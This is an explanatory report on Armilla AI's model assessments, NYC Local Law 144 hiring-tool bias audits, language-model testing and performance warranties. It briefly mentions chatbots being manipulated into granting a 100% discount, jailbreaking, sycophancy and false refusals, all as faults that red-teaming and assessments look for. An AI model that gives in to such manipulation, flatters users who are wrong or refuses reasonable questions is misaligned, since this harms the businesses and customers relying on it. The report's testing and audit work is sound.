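# Armilla AI's independent model assessments and bias audits, and their use in insurance

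## The testing platform and how an assessment works, 2020 to 2023

Armilla AI is a Toronto company that tests other firms' AI systems and insures businesses against the losses those systems can cause. Dan Adamson, Karthik Ramakrishnan and Rahm Hafiz founded it in 2020. At first it sold testing software, and in 2023 it launched assessments as a service. In *About Armilla*, the company now calls itself a specialist in AI liability insurance and credits its years of testing for its ability to price that insurance.

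A model assessment is a structured test of an AI system by people outside the team that built it. Most begin with performance, which is how often the system gives the right output on the task its maker sells it for. Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs are noisy, incomplete or altered by a tester. Fairness concerns how far outcomes or error rates differ between groups of people. Drift is a change in a system's performance over time, often because its inputs change. For example, a lending model that was accurate in 2019 could be inaccurate a year later because the pandemic had changed which borrowers were good risks. Underwriting is how an insurer decides whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price.

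Armilla's founders had already sold AI to cautious customers. Adamson and Hafiz worked together at Outside IQ, which built AI for finance and insurance companies, and then at Exiger, which bought Outside IQ in 2017 (Borthwick, 2021, *Startup aims to make it easier to deploy trustworthy and responsible AI*). Ramakrishnan came from the Canadian company Element AI. Armilla first targeted heavily regulated businesses such as banks, though Adamson told Borthwick that it already had work in health care, human resources and manufacturing.

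Such businesses had several reasons to pay for testing. Governments had begun to write rules for automated decision-making, and European data protection law gave people some right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Some algorithms had also failed in well-known cases. Analytics India Magazine, writing about Armilla's launch, cited a 2019 study which found that an algorithm widely used in US hospitals was less likely to refer Black patients for care than white patients with the same ailment. A firm is poorly placed to vouch for a model it built. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* argues for outside assessment in general, because outsiders can verify a system independently and bring skills a firm may lack.

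### The 2021 platform

Armilla came out of stealth in October 2021 with $1.5 million in funding and a product it called a quality assurance platform. Its launch statement divided the life of a model into five stages (plan, experiment, validate, ship and archive) and offered tools for each. Validation was the core of the platform. The software repeatedly ran "50+ tests" on a model for accuracy, robustness, bias and data drift, among other things. A component called FingerPrint identified the most sensitive or risky parts of a system so that the customer knew what to watch after release. The platform logged every test, problem and fix, and showed the results to executives and compliance staff as well as data scientists.

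Ramakrishnan said in the same statement that the company had found hidden bias against new immigrants in credit data, and models that charged single women more for home insurance. He named no client and gave no figures, so outsiders cannot check either case. Armilla called its platform the first of its kind. Borthwick noted that other startups sold similar tools. Adamson replied that each rival covered only one piece, such as bias or explainability, while Armilla combined them.

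Armilla AI explained the reasoning behind so many tests more clearly in a later blog post, *Why is good AI so hard to achieve?* (2023). Developers usually train a model on one set of data and check it on held-back data. The post argued that this catches a model that has merely memorised its training data, but few other problems. The check cannot show whether the model treats some customers worse than others, or how it weighs its inputs. It also cannot show how the model will perform in conditions absent from the historical data, such as the intensive care numbers of the pandemic, which could break a hospital capacity model.

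The best-known of the first investors was Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He invested together with Nicolas Chapados and Jean-François Gagné, his partners at Apstat. The other early investors were Naval Ravikant's Spearhead fund, Two Small Fish Ventures and C2 Ventures. The startup accelerator Y Combinator also became a backer. Bengio said he invested because models were making more and more critical decisions, so independent validation deserved as much attention and investment as building the models. His reason applies to the field in general. He offered no findings about how well Armilla's own tests worked, so his support shouldn't be read as a technical review of them.

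In September 2022 Armilla and Mila announced a research partnership. Mila said its AI for Humanity team would work with Armilla to explore new ways to detect and reduce bias, and its applied research teams would help develop testing methods for the next generation of machine learning systems. Armilla AI (2022) issued nearly the same text. Both versions quote Bengio as Mila's scientific director, and neither mentions that he had invested in the company. The announcement describes only plans and names no paper, dataset or tool. Searches turn up no joint paper, though one may exist, and some of the work may have gone into Armilla's software without being published.

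### From software to assessments

In August 2023, Armilla launched assessments as a service, moving away from an arrangement in which companies ran testing software on their own models and so were still evaluating themselves. Armilla AI (2023) argued that buyers had grown so wary of AI products that even careful vendors struggled to sell them. It conceded that this wariness might be justified, since the US Federal Trade Commission had recently warned of companies making false or unsupported claims about their AI. Vendors could pay Armilla to test their products and then show customers the results, and large companies could hire it to help vet the AI they were buying.

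Armilla AI starts an assessment by asking the vendor about its data, models, use cases, values, development practices, and any testing and validation already done, according to the company's page for vendors. Armilla's staff then draw up what the company calls a testing blueprint, a plan that both engineers and non-technical managers can follow.

The test plan has to fit the model's use. Armilla's blog gives the example of fraud detection. If one payment in a hundred is fraudulent, a model that approves every payment is 99% accurate but catches no fraud. A tester who measured only accuracy would pass it. The plan has to set out beforehand what success means for the business and which kinds of unequal treatment the law allows in that field. Some insurers are allowed to set prices by gender, for instance, but the same practice would probably be illegal in other fields.

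Armilla then runs the tests, for which it depends on the client. The developer has to supply a sufficiently complete and representative sample of its training and test data and give Armilla access to the model, usually through a programming interface. Armilla examines the sample as part of the assessment, but if the sample leaves out the customers a product serves badly, good results are little evidence of how the product performs for them. Armilla acknowledged its dependence on the client in a description for the UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a collection of case studies. The description also appears in the OECD's international catalogue as *Armilla Verified*. Neither listing is evidence of quality, since the OECD does not vet the tools in its catalogue and the UK government states that a listing is not an endorsement.

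Armilla groups what it examines under seven headings:

- use case and key performance indicators
- bias and fairness
- processes and controls
- explainability and interpretability
- monitoring and oversight
- performance and accuracy
- security and resiliency

A tester can measure performance, fairness and much of security by running the model. Assessing controls and oversight depends more on reading documents and asking people, which is presumably why Armilla describes its assessments as partly qualitative.

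According to Armilla AI's *Solutions for AI assessment & risk transfer*, the client receives an internal report that includes ways to fix the problems found, and a public report for customers and partners. "Eligible clients" also receive the Armilla Verified seal, a badge for their marketing. After an assessment, a vendor can also buy a performance warranty, a product introduced later that compensates customers if the system misses its stated metrics.

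Armilla AI's assessment of SkyHive, which sold software that extracts skills from résumés, gives some idea of how demanding the seal is. In a summary of the assessment, Armilla reported three tests in which staff changed the résumés and ran them again. The software found 97.5% of the same skills after staff removed demographic details and years of experience. It kept 95% accuracy after they added irrelevant text, including passages from old novels. The overlap between the old and new lists of skills fell by 19% when they replaced words with synonyms. SkyHive got the seal, and Armilla described the synonym result as an area for improvement. That seems generous, since applicants describe the same skill in different words.

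The SkyHive case is also one of the few in which Armilla has named its measures. *SkyHive's Applicant Screening Skills Models Now Verified* (Armilla AI, 2024) gives two. Intersection over union is the number of skills that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. If the software first finds ten skills and then, after a change in wording, finds eight of those and two new ones, the score is 8 divided by 12, or about 0.67. Kendall's tau compares the order of two lists, and runs from 1 when the order is the same to −1 when it is exactly reversed. Armilla did not state what score on either measure would have kept SkyHive from getting its seal.

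The rest of Armilla's public material has the same gap. Armilla says that its assessments cover "100+" factors and take as little as one week. It has published no list of the factors and describes them inconsistently. The vendor page mentions both "100+ different factors" and "100+ risk factors", while Armilla AI's *Proprietary AI Testing Technology* uses the number for components of its testing suites. A factor might therefore be a test, a question on a form or a piece of software. The company has not disclosed its pass marks or most of its test methods. It now reports more than 500 completed evaluations, but not how many products fell short. A buyer who sees the seal therefore can't tell whether nearly every assessed product gets one, though vendors have good reason to keep bad results private and Armilla has good reason to protect the methods it sells.

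Armilla's head of distribution, Dawson (2026), later wrote in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* that proprietary frameworks are less likely than open ones to give the wider market a common foundation. Dawson added that evidence is more credible when it follows specifications from a neutral and transparent process.

### An illustration with 1,000 cases

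The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a tester runs a model on 1,000 cases with known correct answers, 900 from people in group A and 100 from people in group B. The tester then alters the inputs, for example by adding typing errors and blank fields, and runs all 1,000 again.

| Test run | Cases | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |
| Group A | 900 | 846 | 94% |
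| Group B | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| All cases, altered inputs | 1,000 | 840 | 84% |

A performance test uses only the first row, which shows that the model is right 92% of the time. If the vendor promised 90%, it has kept its promise.

For the fairness test, the tester splits the same results by group. The only new data needed is a record of each person's group. The model gives wrong answers for 6% of group A and 26% of group B, more than four times the rate. This gap is hard to see in the overall error rate because group B makes up only a tenth of the cases. With only a hundred cases in group B, chance could shift its figure by eight or nine points either way, but it is very unlikely to produce a gap of 20 points.

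The robustness test compares the first row with the last. Accuracy drops by only eight points, but the number of mistakes doubles, from 80 to 160. The total doesn't show which group had the extra errors, so a careful tester would split the altered results by group as well.

None of these tests measures drift, because they all use a single batch of cases. But the table does show how drift could arise. If group B makes up 30% of the cases a year later, and the model is as accurate with each group as before, overall accuracy will be 0.7 × 94% + 0.3 × 74% = 88%. The vendor will then miss its 90% even though the model hasn't changed.

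Whether this model should pass depends on the thresholds. It would meet a 90% performance threshold but fail any rule that capped the gap between groups at ten points. Two assessors with identical measurements could reach opposite verdicts, so Armilla's silence about its thresholds matters more than its silence about the number of factors.

### AutoAlign and AutoGuard

In 2023 Armilla also began to sell tools that changed how AI systems behaved. In June it launched AutoAlign for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *Armilla AI debuts AutoAlign* describes two ways it worked. With open models, customers could write a goal in plain language, such as not assuming a person's gender from their job, and the software would train the model further to meet it. Customers could not retrain closed models such as GPT-4 at the time, so AutoAlign set up guardrails,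 filters that changed or blocked their inputs and outputs. Prices started at about $10,000 a year.

The retraining could overcorrect. In a demonstration Adamson gave for TechTarget's *Resume company builds non-biased generative AI feature*, the original model depicted every chief executive as a man, and an overtuned version depicted every one as a woman. Adamson said customers had to be careful with the retraining.

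AutoGuard, which Armilla AI (2023) called a firewall, followed in September 2023. It sat between a customer's application and the language model, and came with ready-made controls against leaks of private information, racial bias and attempts to bypass the model's safety rules. For custom controls, the software generated its own test data, looked for weaknesses in the filter and strengthened it. Armilla renamed the retraining product AutoTune, and AutoAlign became the name of the platform that included both products.

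Armilla was now selling both assessments that found faults in AI systems and software that fixed them. In April 2024 it split off the software as a new company, also named AutoAlign. Adamson became the new firm's interim chief executive and Hafiz its chief technology officer, while Ramakrishnan took over as head of Armilla. To explain the split, Adamson said in BetaKit's *AutoAlign spins off from Armilla AI, launches firewall solution for LLMs* that the company had received advice not to insure models that it also secured. He spoke of "an inherent conflict" in VentureBeat's *AutoAlign spins off from Armilla, launches AI security platform Sidecar*. AutoAlign also said the split separated model security from AI insurance.

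Assessments stayed with Armilla, so the software and assessment businesses ended up in separate companies, though Adamson kept a role at Armilla. For about eight months before the separation, a vendor could have bought both a finding of bias and a fix for it from the same firm, though there is no sign that any did. Armilla's current assessments page still offers the companies it assesses tailored guidance on fixing weaknesses, and describes its specialists as an extension of the client's own risk team.

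## Bias audits of hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144, from 2023

Armilla chose the tests and pass marks itself in most of its assessments, but New York City prescribes the calculations for bias audits of hiring software. Local Law 144, a 2021 law that the city began enforcing on 5 July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call it the world's first law to make companies carry out and publish such audits of commercial products.

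### What employers have to do

The law covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), which score, rank or screen people for hiring or promotion. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), it applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that treats a score as one of several equal factors needs no audit. In practice, employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

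An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) must have an independent audit no more than a year old. It must post a summary of the results on its website, along with the date it began using the tool. It must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice and tell them what the tool will assess. The notice has to explain how to ask for an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

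*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, states explicitly that these duties fall on employers, not on their software vendors. Vendors may still commission an audit, and an employer may rely on one that pools data from many customers if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

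### The calculations

The auditor works out one of two rates for each group, depending on whether the tool selects people or scores them, and then compares the groups:

- selection rate = people in the group whom the tool moves forward ÷ people in the group who applied
- scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ people in the group who received a score
- impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

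The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor must also report how many people are left out of the figures because their sex or race is unknown, which is 250 in this example.

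An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if it explains why and still publishes the group's size and rate. The groups that must be included can still be very small. In another of the city's examples, which has 168 applicants with scores for "culture fit", some of these groups have only four people, or 2.4% of the sample. Three of the 12 Asian women in the example score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, which gives the women an impact ratio of 25% ÷ 75% = 0.33. One more Asian woman above the median would raise it to about 0.44.

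Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. It does not adopt the usual benchmark, the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. According to the department's FAQ, employers don't have to take any specific action because of an audit's results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.33, keep using the tool and still comply with the law, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

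### Who counts as independent

The city defines an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit. The auditor can't have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. The auditor also can't have an employment relationship with the vendor or an employer that uses the tool, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either, at any point during the audit. An ordinary audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, since vendors may hire auditors.

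The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. While the city was drafting the rule, a member of the public objected to this in a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The commenter said that AI auditing was becoming an industry with its own economic interests, and that financial auditors, by contrast, have to follow rules.

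Armilla's services are borderline under this definition. Its assessments came with advice on fixing the client's model, and the rule does not define when such advice counts as involvement in developing the tool. Armilla later sold guarantees as well, and one covering the same tool might count as a financial interest if it were in force during an audit.

### Armilla's two cases

In *AI Assessment and Auditing*, Armilla AI offered clients a bias audit report and a public summary, with the required selection rates and impact ratios, to post on their websites. It expected the law to affect hundreds of employers and recruitment agencies in the city, and their vendors. It also said the audit would examine whether a system was discriminating. Impact ratios alone can't determine this, because a low ratio may have a lawful explanation and an acceptable one can hide unfair treatment in a particular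 job.

One client was hireEZ, which sells software for finding job candidates and matching them to openings. In a testimonial on Armilla AI's *Assess Risk With the AI Experts*, hireEZ's legal counsel, Walter Zhang, said that Armilla's bias assessment had helped the company "voluntarily align" with rules such as Local Law 144 and answer customers' questions. As a vendor, hireEZ had no duty to arrange an audit. The law also doesn't cover tools that search résumé banks or contact people who have not applied, though it could cover the matching tool if an employer used it to rank applicants. Zhang gave no rates, ratios or sample sizes, so his testimonial is not evidence that the tool is fair.

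Armilla AI's *Applicant Scoring Vendor* (April 2024), a short case study, describes the other client without naming it. The vendor's software matched applications to job descriptions, and regulators had begun to scrutinise its claims about fairness. Armilla inferred each candidate's gender and ethnicity from their first name and surname, added the results to the data, and compared outcomes between groups using the law's method. It wrote that the assessment "convinced regulators" that the platform complied with local laws. Armilla did not identify the regulators or publish the ratios.

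In the case study, Armilla first wrote that the vendor "must" comply with Local Law 144, but then that the assessment helped it align with the law voluntarily. The second version fits the city's rules better. The case study ends with a quotation from an unnamed legal counsel that is nearly identical to Zhang's, so the unnamed vendor may be hireEZ. If so, Armilla's public record under this law includes one client, not two.

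### Inferring gender and ethnicity from names

The case study's method, which inferred demographics from names, is a more serious problem than its wording. The department had ruled out such methods in an FAQ published ten months earlier: "Imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit." Under the city's reading, no employer could have relied on Armilla's analysis as its Local Law 144 audit. An auditor without enough real records may instead use other employers' data or test data, which is any data that did not come from actual use of the tool.

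The analysis can still be useful. A vendor may voluntarily check its product however it likes, and because many applicants never state their race, there may be no check at all without inferred data. The regulators in the case study were concerned about the vendor's marketing claims, so they may have been applying another law with different data standards. But name-based inference produces errors, and even random errors can change an audit's result.

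Suppose groups A and B have 100 applicants each, and a tool selects 50 from A and 35 from B. The true impact ratio is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70. Now suppose the auditor's software wrongly assigns 20% of each group to the other, and these errors are unrelated to who was selected.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, true | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| B, true | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |
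| A, as labelled | 80 from A, 20 from B | 40 + 7 = 47 | 47% | 1.00 |
| B, as labelled | 80 from B, 20 from A | 28 + 10 = 38 | 38% | 0.81 |

The tool has not changed, but it now passes the four-fifths rule. Each labelled group mixes people from both real groups, so the gap between their rates shrinks from 15 points to nine. An auditor who knew the labelling error rate could correct for this.

The correction would fail if the errors were related to selection. Suppose the tool reacts to names, or to something that goes with them. The 20 members of B with names typical of A are then selected at group A's rate, so ten are selected. The 20 members of A with names typical of B are selected at group B's rate, so seven are selected. If the true totals are still 50 and 35, the labelled groups have 53 and 32 selected, for a ratio of 0.60, so here the inference exaggerates the gap. Armilla gave no error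 rate for its method, so a reader of the case study can't tell how far its results were off, or in which direction.

### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough study of audits under the law. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has filed complaints about hiring software, but the team published its data and code for others to check. The city keeps no public collection of audits, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024, containing 116 audits by 11 identified auditors. Each combination of tool and job counted as a separate audit.

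At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, but a full audit contains many ratios (the city's first example has 23), often for very small groups, so a low one somewhere is likely. In the smaller set of reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. All of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

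Missing data was a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several these people far outnumbered those with complete records. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates each group could have had. If *x* applicants have no recorded race, the lowest rate for a group comes from assuming that all *x* belong to it and that the tool rejected them all:

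people selected ÷ (applicants + *x*)

The highest comes from assuming that the tool selected them all:

(people selected + *x*) ÷ (applicants + *x*)

In the city's first example, 170 of 390 Black applicants were selected, and another 250 people were of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be from 27% (170 of 640) to 66% (420 of 640). Dividing by the white rate of 52% gives an impact ratio between 0.51 and 1.27, compared with the 0.84 reported in the audit.

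Across the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing people came from one group, which the researchers accept is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same demographic mix as the rest, the share fell to 28%. Both figures measure how much the audits leave unknown, not how many tools are biased.

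Gerchick and colleagues also criticised the scoring rate. Employers set their own cut-offs, so a comparison at the median is of little use to one that interviews only the top tenth of applicants. Two groups could be equally likely to score above the median even if almost nobody from one group scored in the top tenth.

About one report in six used test data, and the quality varied widely. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. The department requires only an explanation of where test data came from, so its rules appear to allow random scores but not estimates of real applicants' ethnicity. Armilla's method did not follow the city's guidance, but it used the tool's real output.

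The paper does not mention Armilla. The most common auditors in its findings were Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI. A separate search found no public summary signed by Armilla, although one may exist on an employer's careers page. The researchers expected that they had missed some audits, and Armilla's known clients were vendors that did not have to publish anything.

### One ratio for many jobs

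Even an audit with complete data can conceal problems if it pools results from many jobs and employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect using records of about 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games. The records covered 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The researchers were from Stanford and two other universities, and pymetrics could not edit or veto their research.

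In the pooled data, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. By that standard, 10.62% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

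The researchers explain the discrepancy with an analogy. If a tool recommended only men for doctor jobs and only women for nurse jobs, the totals for men and women could still match. US guidelines call for testing for discrimination job by job, but the city's example audit merges data from several employers. The department's FAQ confirms that those employers need not have been hiring for the same kind of position.

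Bommasani and colleagues relied on applicants' own statements of race, without imputing any. About 60% of applicants had given no answer, and the researchers think they undercounted adverse impact as a result. Their results come from a single vendor with an unusual product. Adverse impact also isn't automatically illegal, since an employer may be able to justify the test. The pooling problem is arithmetic, however, and applies to any vendor with many customers. Armilla advertised one bias assessment "per system" and did not state in its case study whether it broke the results down by employer or position.

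### Enforcement and later changes

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

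Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. A reviewer who missed such faults might also have overlooked the ban on inferred data. If the regulators Armilla convinced were from this department, their approval would be weak evidence that the audit followed the rules.

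Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits, and DLA Piper advises employers on compliance, so both firms benefit if employers expect stricter enforcement. Both predict it, but the department's response, as Timko and Schmidt report it, was mixed. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review bias audits more closely. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

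A 2025 federal executive order put disparate-impact liability, the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule, under scrutiny, and Bommasani and colleagues considered its effect on employment law still unclear. In August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still listed the audit, publication and notice requirements. It also included a notice that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023, so the department may not keep the page up to date.

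## Language model assessments and performance warranties, 2023 to 2025

Several of Armilla's later clients sold products built on large language models. The text these products generate is much harder to grade than a hiring tool's scores or selections, which an auditor can count. In the same period, Armilla began backing its assessments with a warranty that pays the buyer if a product fails to meet its metrics.

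### Why language models are harder to test

A classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as fraudulent and legitimate payments. The consultancy Thoughtworks points out that narrow tasks like this have well-established measures. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags. A customer service chatbot has no fixed list of answers. Two correct replies about refunds may share few words, and a fluent, polite reply may misstate the shop's policy. The tester has to decide what counts as correct, and then a person or another model has to judge every reply.

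Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in ten, a tester who asks it once will miss the fault 90% of the time. Asking five times gives a 41% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.9⁵), and asking 20 times gives an 88% chance. Each repetition makes the test more expensive, especially if people do the grading.

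Public benchmarks are cheaper, but they may have little to do with the product. Cairns (2024), who led assessments at Armilla, reviewed about 20 of them for the company in *Moving Beyond Generic Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*. Some test school mathematics or general knowledge, while a shop's chatbot has to answer questions about the shop's products. A legal test may apply to only one country. A benchmark's answers may also have been in a model's training data. Cairns gives the example of a customer service chatbot that a user can talk into a 100% discount. It may do more damage than one that explains how to make a poison, because the recipe is easy to find elsewhere, yet standard safety tests are unlikely to cover discounts.

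Cairns accepted that good benchmark scores probably correlate with good models in general. Armilla sells custom tests, so it had a commercial interest in the rest of the argument, but Fortune (2025) published much the same criticism of the benchmarks that model developers advertise.

Armilla's alternative includes red-teaming, in which testers play attackers or difficult customers and try to make a system fail. *AI Warranties Gain Ground* (2025) describes "scenario-based" red-teaming as simulating attacks to find weaknesses before customers or regulators do. Armilla has not published its scenarios, but one for a shop's chatbot might be a customer who keeps pressing for that discount. A clean result means only that these testers did not break the system with the time and methods they had.

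### Accend's risk ratings

Accend sold software that helped banks and financial technology companies check the businesses they took on as customers. Its Business Risk Evaluation System used a language model to assign each business to an industry and rate its risk, using criteria the bank could set. Accend's co-founder, Joseph Zhou, said the company needed an independent audit to bid for a large customer's contract and had little time to get one.

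Armilla published a summary, *Accend’s Business Risk Evaluation System*, in December 2024. The system passed in every area. Armilla's staff altered some inputs and left others incomplete, and reported that accuracy stayed high, but they did not describe the alterations. The test with incomplete inputs is particularly hard to interpret without details, because the best response may be to give no rating when most of the information about a business is missing. Armilla did not report whether the system ever did so.

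The staff also ran the system several times on the same inputs. They found "slight variation" in how it classified businesses, but judged its risk assessments to be consistent. Armilla did not say what percentage of classifications changed. Even slight variation can matter to a bank that uses the output to decide which customers need a closer look. If 2% of classifications changed between runs, for example, a bank with 10,000 business customers would get a different answer for 200 of them.

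In its governance review, Armilla found that Accend tested its system regularly, monitored its performance and developed it securely. Accend also had a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's review of how a service company protects data. These practices and the report do not establish that the ratings are right. Armilla credited Accend's data governance and security practices with minimising the risk of bias, but its summary includes no fairness test results.

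The summary mentions accuracy scores for the United States and the European Union but doesn't give them. It also omits the sample sizes, the pass marks and what Armilla compared the ratings with. Analysts can disagree about how risky a business is, so "accuracy" might mean agreement with human reviewers, with Accend's own labels or with what later happened to the businesses. Accend's prospective customer may have seen more in the full report, but everyone else knows only that the system passed.

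### TELUS and WorkTango

The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS hired Armilla to assess a support chatbot available to more than 20 million subscribers in English and French. Armilla (2025) tested it automatically and by hand, and reported high performance, reliability, safety and security in both languages. Neither company published scores, so outsiders can't check whether French speakers get equally good answers. TELUS also had the accounting firm KPMG evaluate the chatbot against a privacy standard, according to TELUS Digital's *Promoting responsible AI with three innovative offerings*.

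An earlier and more informative case study, Armilla's *Large Telco* (2024), probably describes the same chatbot, since its closing quotation is very similar to one from TELUS's director of data ethics. Armilla used 15,000 prompts and measured, among other things, faithfulness (whether answers stick to the source material), false refusals (how often the chatbot declines reasonable questions) and sycophancy (whether it agrees with users who are wrong). Armilla found "30% more issues" than the client's own team, and the client added guardrails. Armilla did not report how many issues either team found or how serious they were.

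WorkTango sells software for employee surveys. Its chief product officer, Nadir Ebrahim, said Armilla's assessment gave the company the confidence to launch an AI feature. A nearly identical quotation appears in Armilla's *Assessment of LLM-Powered Employee Feedback Solution for an HRTech Vendor* (2024), so WorkTango is probably the unnamed vendor. The vendor's feature summarised employees' comments. Armilla found that the summaries were inconsistent, traced this to how the vendor fed data to the model, and suggested a fix before launch. This is the clearest example among Armilla's published cases of an assessment finding a specific fault and its cause.

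The vendor had only a small sample of comments and no correct answers to check the summaries against. Armilla therefore created substitute labels, generated more data and inferred the employees' demographics. An outsider can't tell how good the substitutes were, and any mistakes in them would carry over into the results. Armilla also calculated impact ratios by the method in Local Law 144 and described the differences as "acceptable under the law", though it acknowledged that the law would not strictly cover the tool. The law does not set an acceptable level of difference, and New York City does not allow inferred demographics in audits under the law.

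### The Armilla Guaranteed warranty

On 28 September 2023, Armilla launched Armilla Guaranteed, a performance warranty backed by the reinsurers Swiss Re and Greenlight Re and the insurer Chaucer (Armilla, 2023). A reinsurer takes on part of insurers' risks in return for part of the premium. Armilla had designed the warranty in an accelerator run by the insurance market Lloyd's.

The first user was BUDDI AI, whose software assigns billing codes to medical records. It promised hospitals that it would automatically code more than 70% of patient charts each month with 95% accuracy. Armilla said at the time that its assessments took "just a few hours", which seems short for checking such a promise. Its later material gives a minimum of one week.

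The fullest public account of the terms comes from One80 Intermediaries, an American insurance wholesaler that offered the warranty. The table combines One80's *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) with the caps in its *Brokers' Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Actual contracts may differ from these sample terms.

| Term | Sample wording, June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | The buyer of the AI model |
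| Period | One year, renewable |
| Promise | The model will meet the performance and fairness metrics in Armilla's assessment |
| Most it will pay | The model's annual cost, up to $1 million per contract |
| Cap across all customers of one model | $3 million |
| Deductible | None |
| Premium | 3% to 5% of the subscription price |
| Assessment fee | $10,000 to $20,000, charged once per model |

Suppose a company pays $200,000 a year for a model. The warranty costs $6,000 to $10,000 and pays at most $200,000, even if the model's mistakes cost the company $2 million, so it works more like a refund than liability insurance. Fifteen such customers claiming the full amount would use up the $3 million cap for the model. The cap protects the insurers because a single fault can affect every customer at once.

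The price also suggests that the backers expected to pay in full on fewer than three to five contracts in a hundred each year. The premium is 3% to 5% of the maximum payout, so they would lose money above that rate, even before expenses.

The warranty's metrics come from the assessment, so the choice of metric determines what the buyer is guaranteed. Armilla has given two examples of what a vendor might guarantee: 92% accuracy on a defined dataset, or a chatbot that produces a 20% reduction in the number of customers who escalate their problem. The second is closer to what a business wants, but a chatbot could also achieve it by making human staff harder to reach.

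#### Making a claim

A buyer who thinks the model has missed its metrics must first tell the vendor, which then has a set period to fix the fault. If the vendor doesn't fix it, the buyer submits a claim to Armilla with the relevant dates, the expected results, the data needed to reproduce the failure and access to the version of the model in use. Armilla checks the claim and, if it is valid, pays the buyer directly. The buyer therefore needs a reliable record of the correct answers for its own cases, which many companies don't keep. Armilla also decides whether its own assessment was wrong, since the terms state that it is "only warranting the effectiveness and accuracy" of its verification services.

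The exclusions cover many of the ways in which AI products fail:

- data that is missing, inaccurate, incomplete or misleading compared with the data Armilla tested
- uses outside the vendor's terms or the assessment report
- changes by the vendor that alter the model's performance
- cyberattacks and adversarial attacks
- outages, wars and natural disasters
- faults in steps before or after the model that the agreement doesn't cover
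- faults arising from government or regulatory action

It is unclear how far these terms cover drift. When a lender's applicants change, the new data may be complete and accurate but still unlike the test data. The wording also covers changes by the vendor but not changes by the company that supplies the underlying language model, which may update the model without the vendor changing anything.

The exclusion of adversarial attacks is awkward because Armilla sells red-teaming, yet the warranty would not pay out for an attack that the red team missed. Later terms may be broader, since Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* gives the example of a bank's AI assistant whose developer used the warranty to support claims about its resistance to jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into breaking its safety rules.

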